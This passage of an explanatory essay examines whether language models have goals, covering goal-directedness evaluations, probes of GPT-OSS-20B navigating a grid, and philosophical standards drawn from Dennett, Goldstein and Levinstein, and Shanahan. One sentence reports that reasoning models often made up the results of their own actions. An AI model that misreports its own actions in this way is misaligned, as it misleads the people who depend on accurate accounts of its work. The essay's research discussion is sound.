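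The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks and mostly matched how readily they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait rather than an effect of one prompt. The low scores are harder to interpret because developers may have trained the models to finish quickly, and a model that skipped measurements could have been pursuing that aim instead. The models are now old, and the study left out reasoning models because they often made up the results of their own actions. The study measured only how well models pursue a goal someone gives them, so it can't show whether they have other goals.

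In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through a grid towards a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance, as we would expect if it was responding to the goal and not to familiar layouts. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

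When there was no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A test of goals needs to detect this kind of habit. The habit shows that the model pursued the goal imperfectly, although it still reached the goal in 98.9% of these attempts.

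Nonlinear probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, usually placing the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on this map. The model may therefore have been moving toward the goal but representing its location slightly inaccurately. Chance could account for part of the 57.9%, because there are only four possible moves and more than one can be right.

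The interventions were less successful. Changing the activations affected the model's choice of move only when the researchers replaced them in every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or just before the model's answer. Replacing that much is close to changing the prompt, so although the model represents where the goal is, the interventions don't prove that this particular representation guides its moves.

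### What counts as having a goal?

Part of the disagreement is about what "goal" means. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has goals if treating it as having them is a good way to predict what it will do. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes the general view, which is roughly that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. This standard does not depend on what is inside the system.

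A stricter standard requires an internal state that represents the goal and drives behaviour. Andreas suggests that a "desire" is a part of a system's state that strongly predicts what it will do but doesn't depend on what it has observed. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation.

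The strictest standard requires the system to have interests, so that achieving the goal would be good for it. A chess program can meet the other two standards even though, as far as anyone can tell, losing isn't bad for it. Shanahan and colleagues seem to mean something like this when they write that a chatbot acts but doesn't act "for itself".

| Standard | Base model | Model trained to act as an agent |
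|---|---|---|
| Assuming the goal predicts behaviour | Yes for a character in one text, but no single goal fits all its texts | Usually yes, for the task it has been given |
| An internal representation of the goal drives behaviour | Yes in simple cases, such as the intention to praise a product | Partly shown: probes can locate the goal, but its effect on actions is uncertain |
| Achieving the goal serves the system's interests | No evidence | Unknown |

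Anthropic's researchers say it is plausible but highly uncertain that AI systems have moral status. Success at a task isn't evidence for or against this, because a model could finish every job it was given without benefiting from any of them.

The pretraining objective doesn't determine whether a model has goals by any of these standards. Karvonen's chess model and the Othello network that learned from random games were both trained only to predict the next token. The chess model learned from people who were trying to win, so assuming that it is trying to win helps predict its moves. The same assumption would be useless for the Othello network, which learned from random moves. By Dennett's standard, then, only the chess model has a goal. Whether a representation drives a network's moves depends on the mechanism that training produced, and a formula for prediction error doesn't establish whether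 anything can go well or badly for the network.
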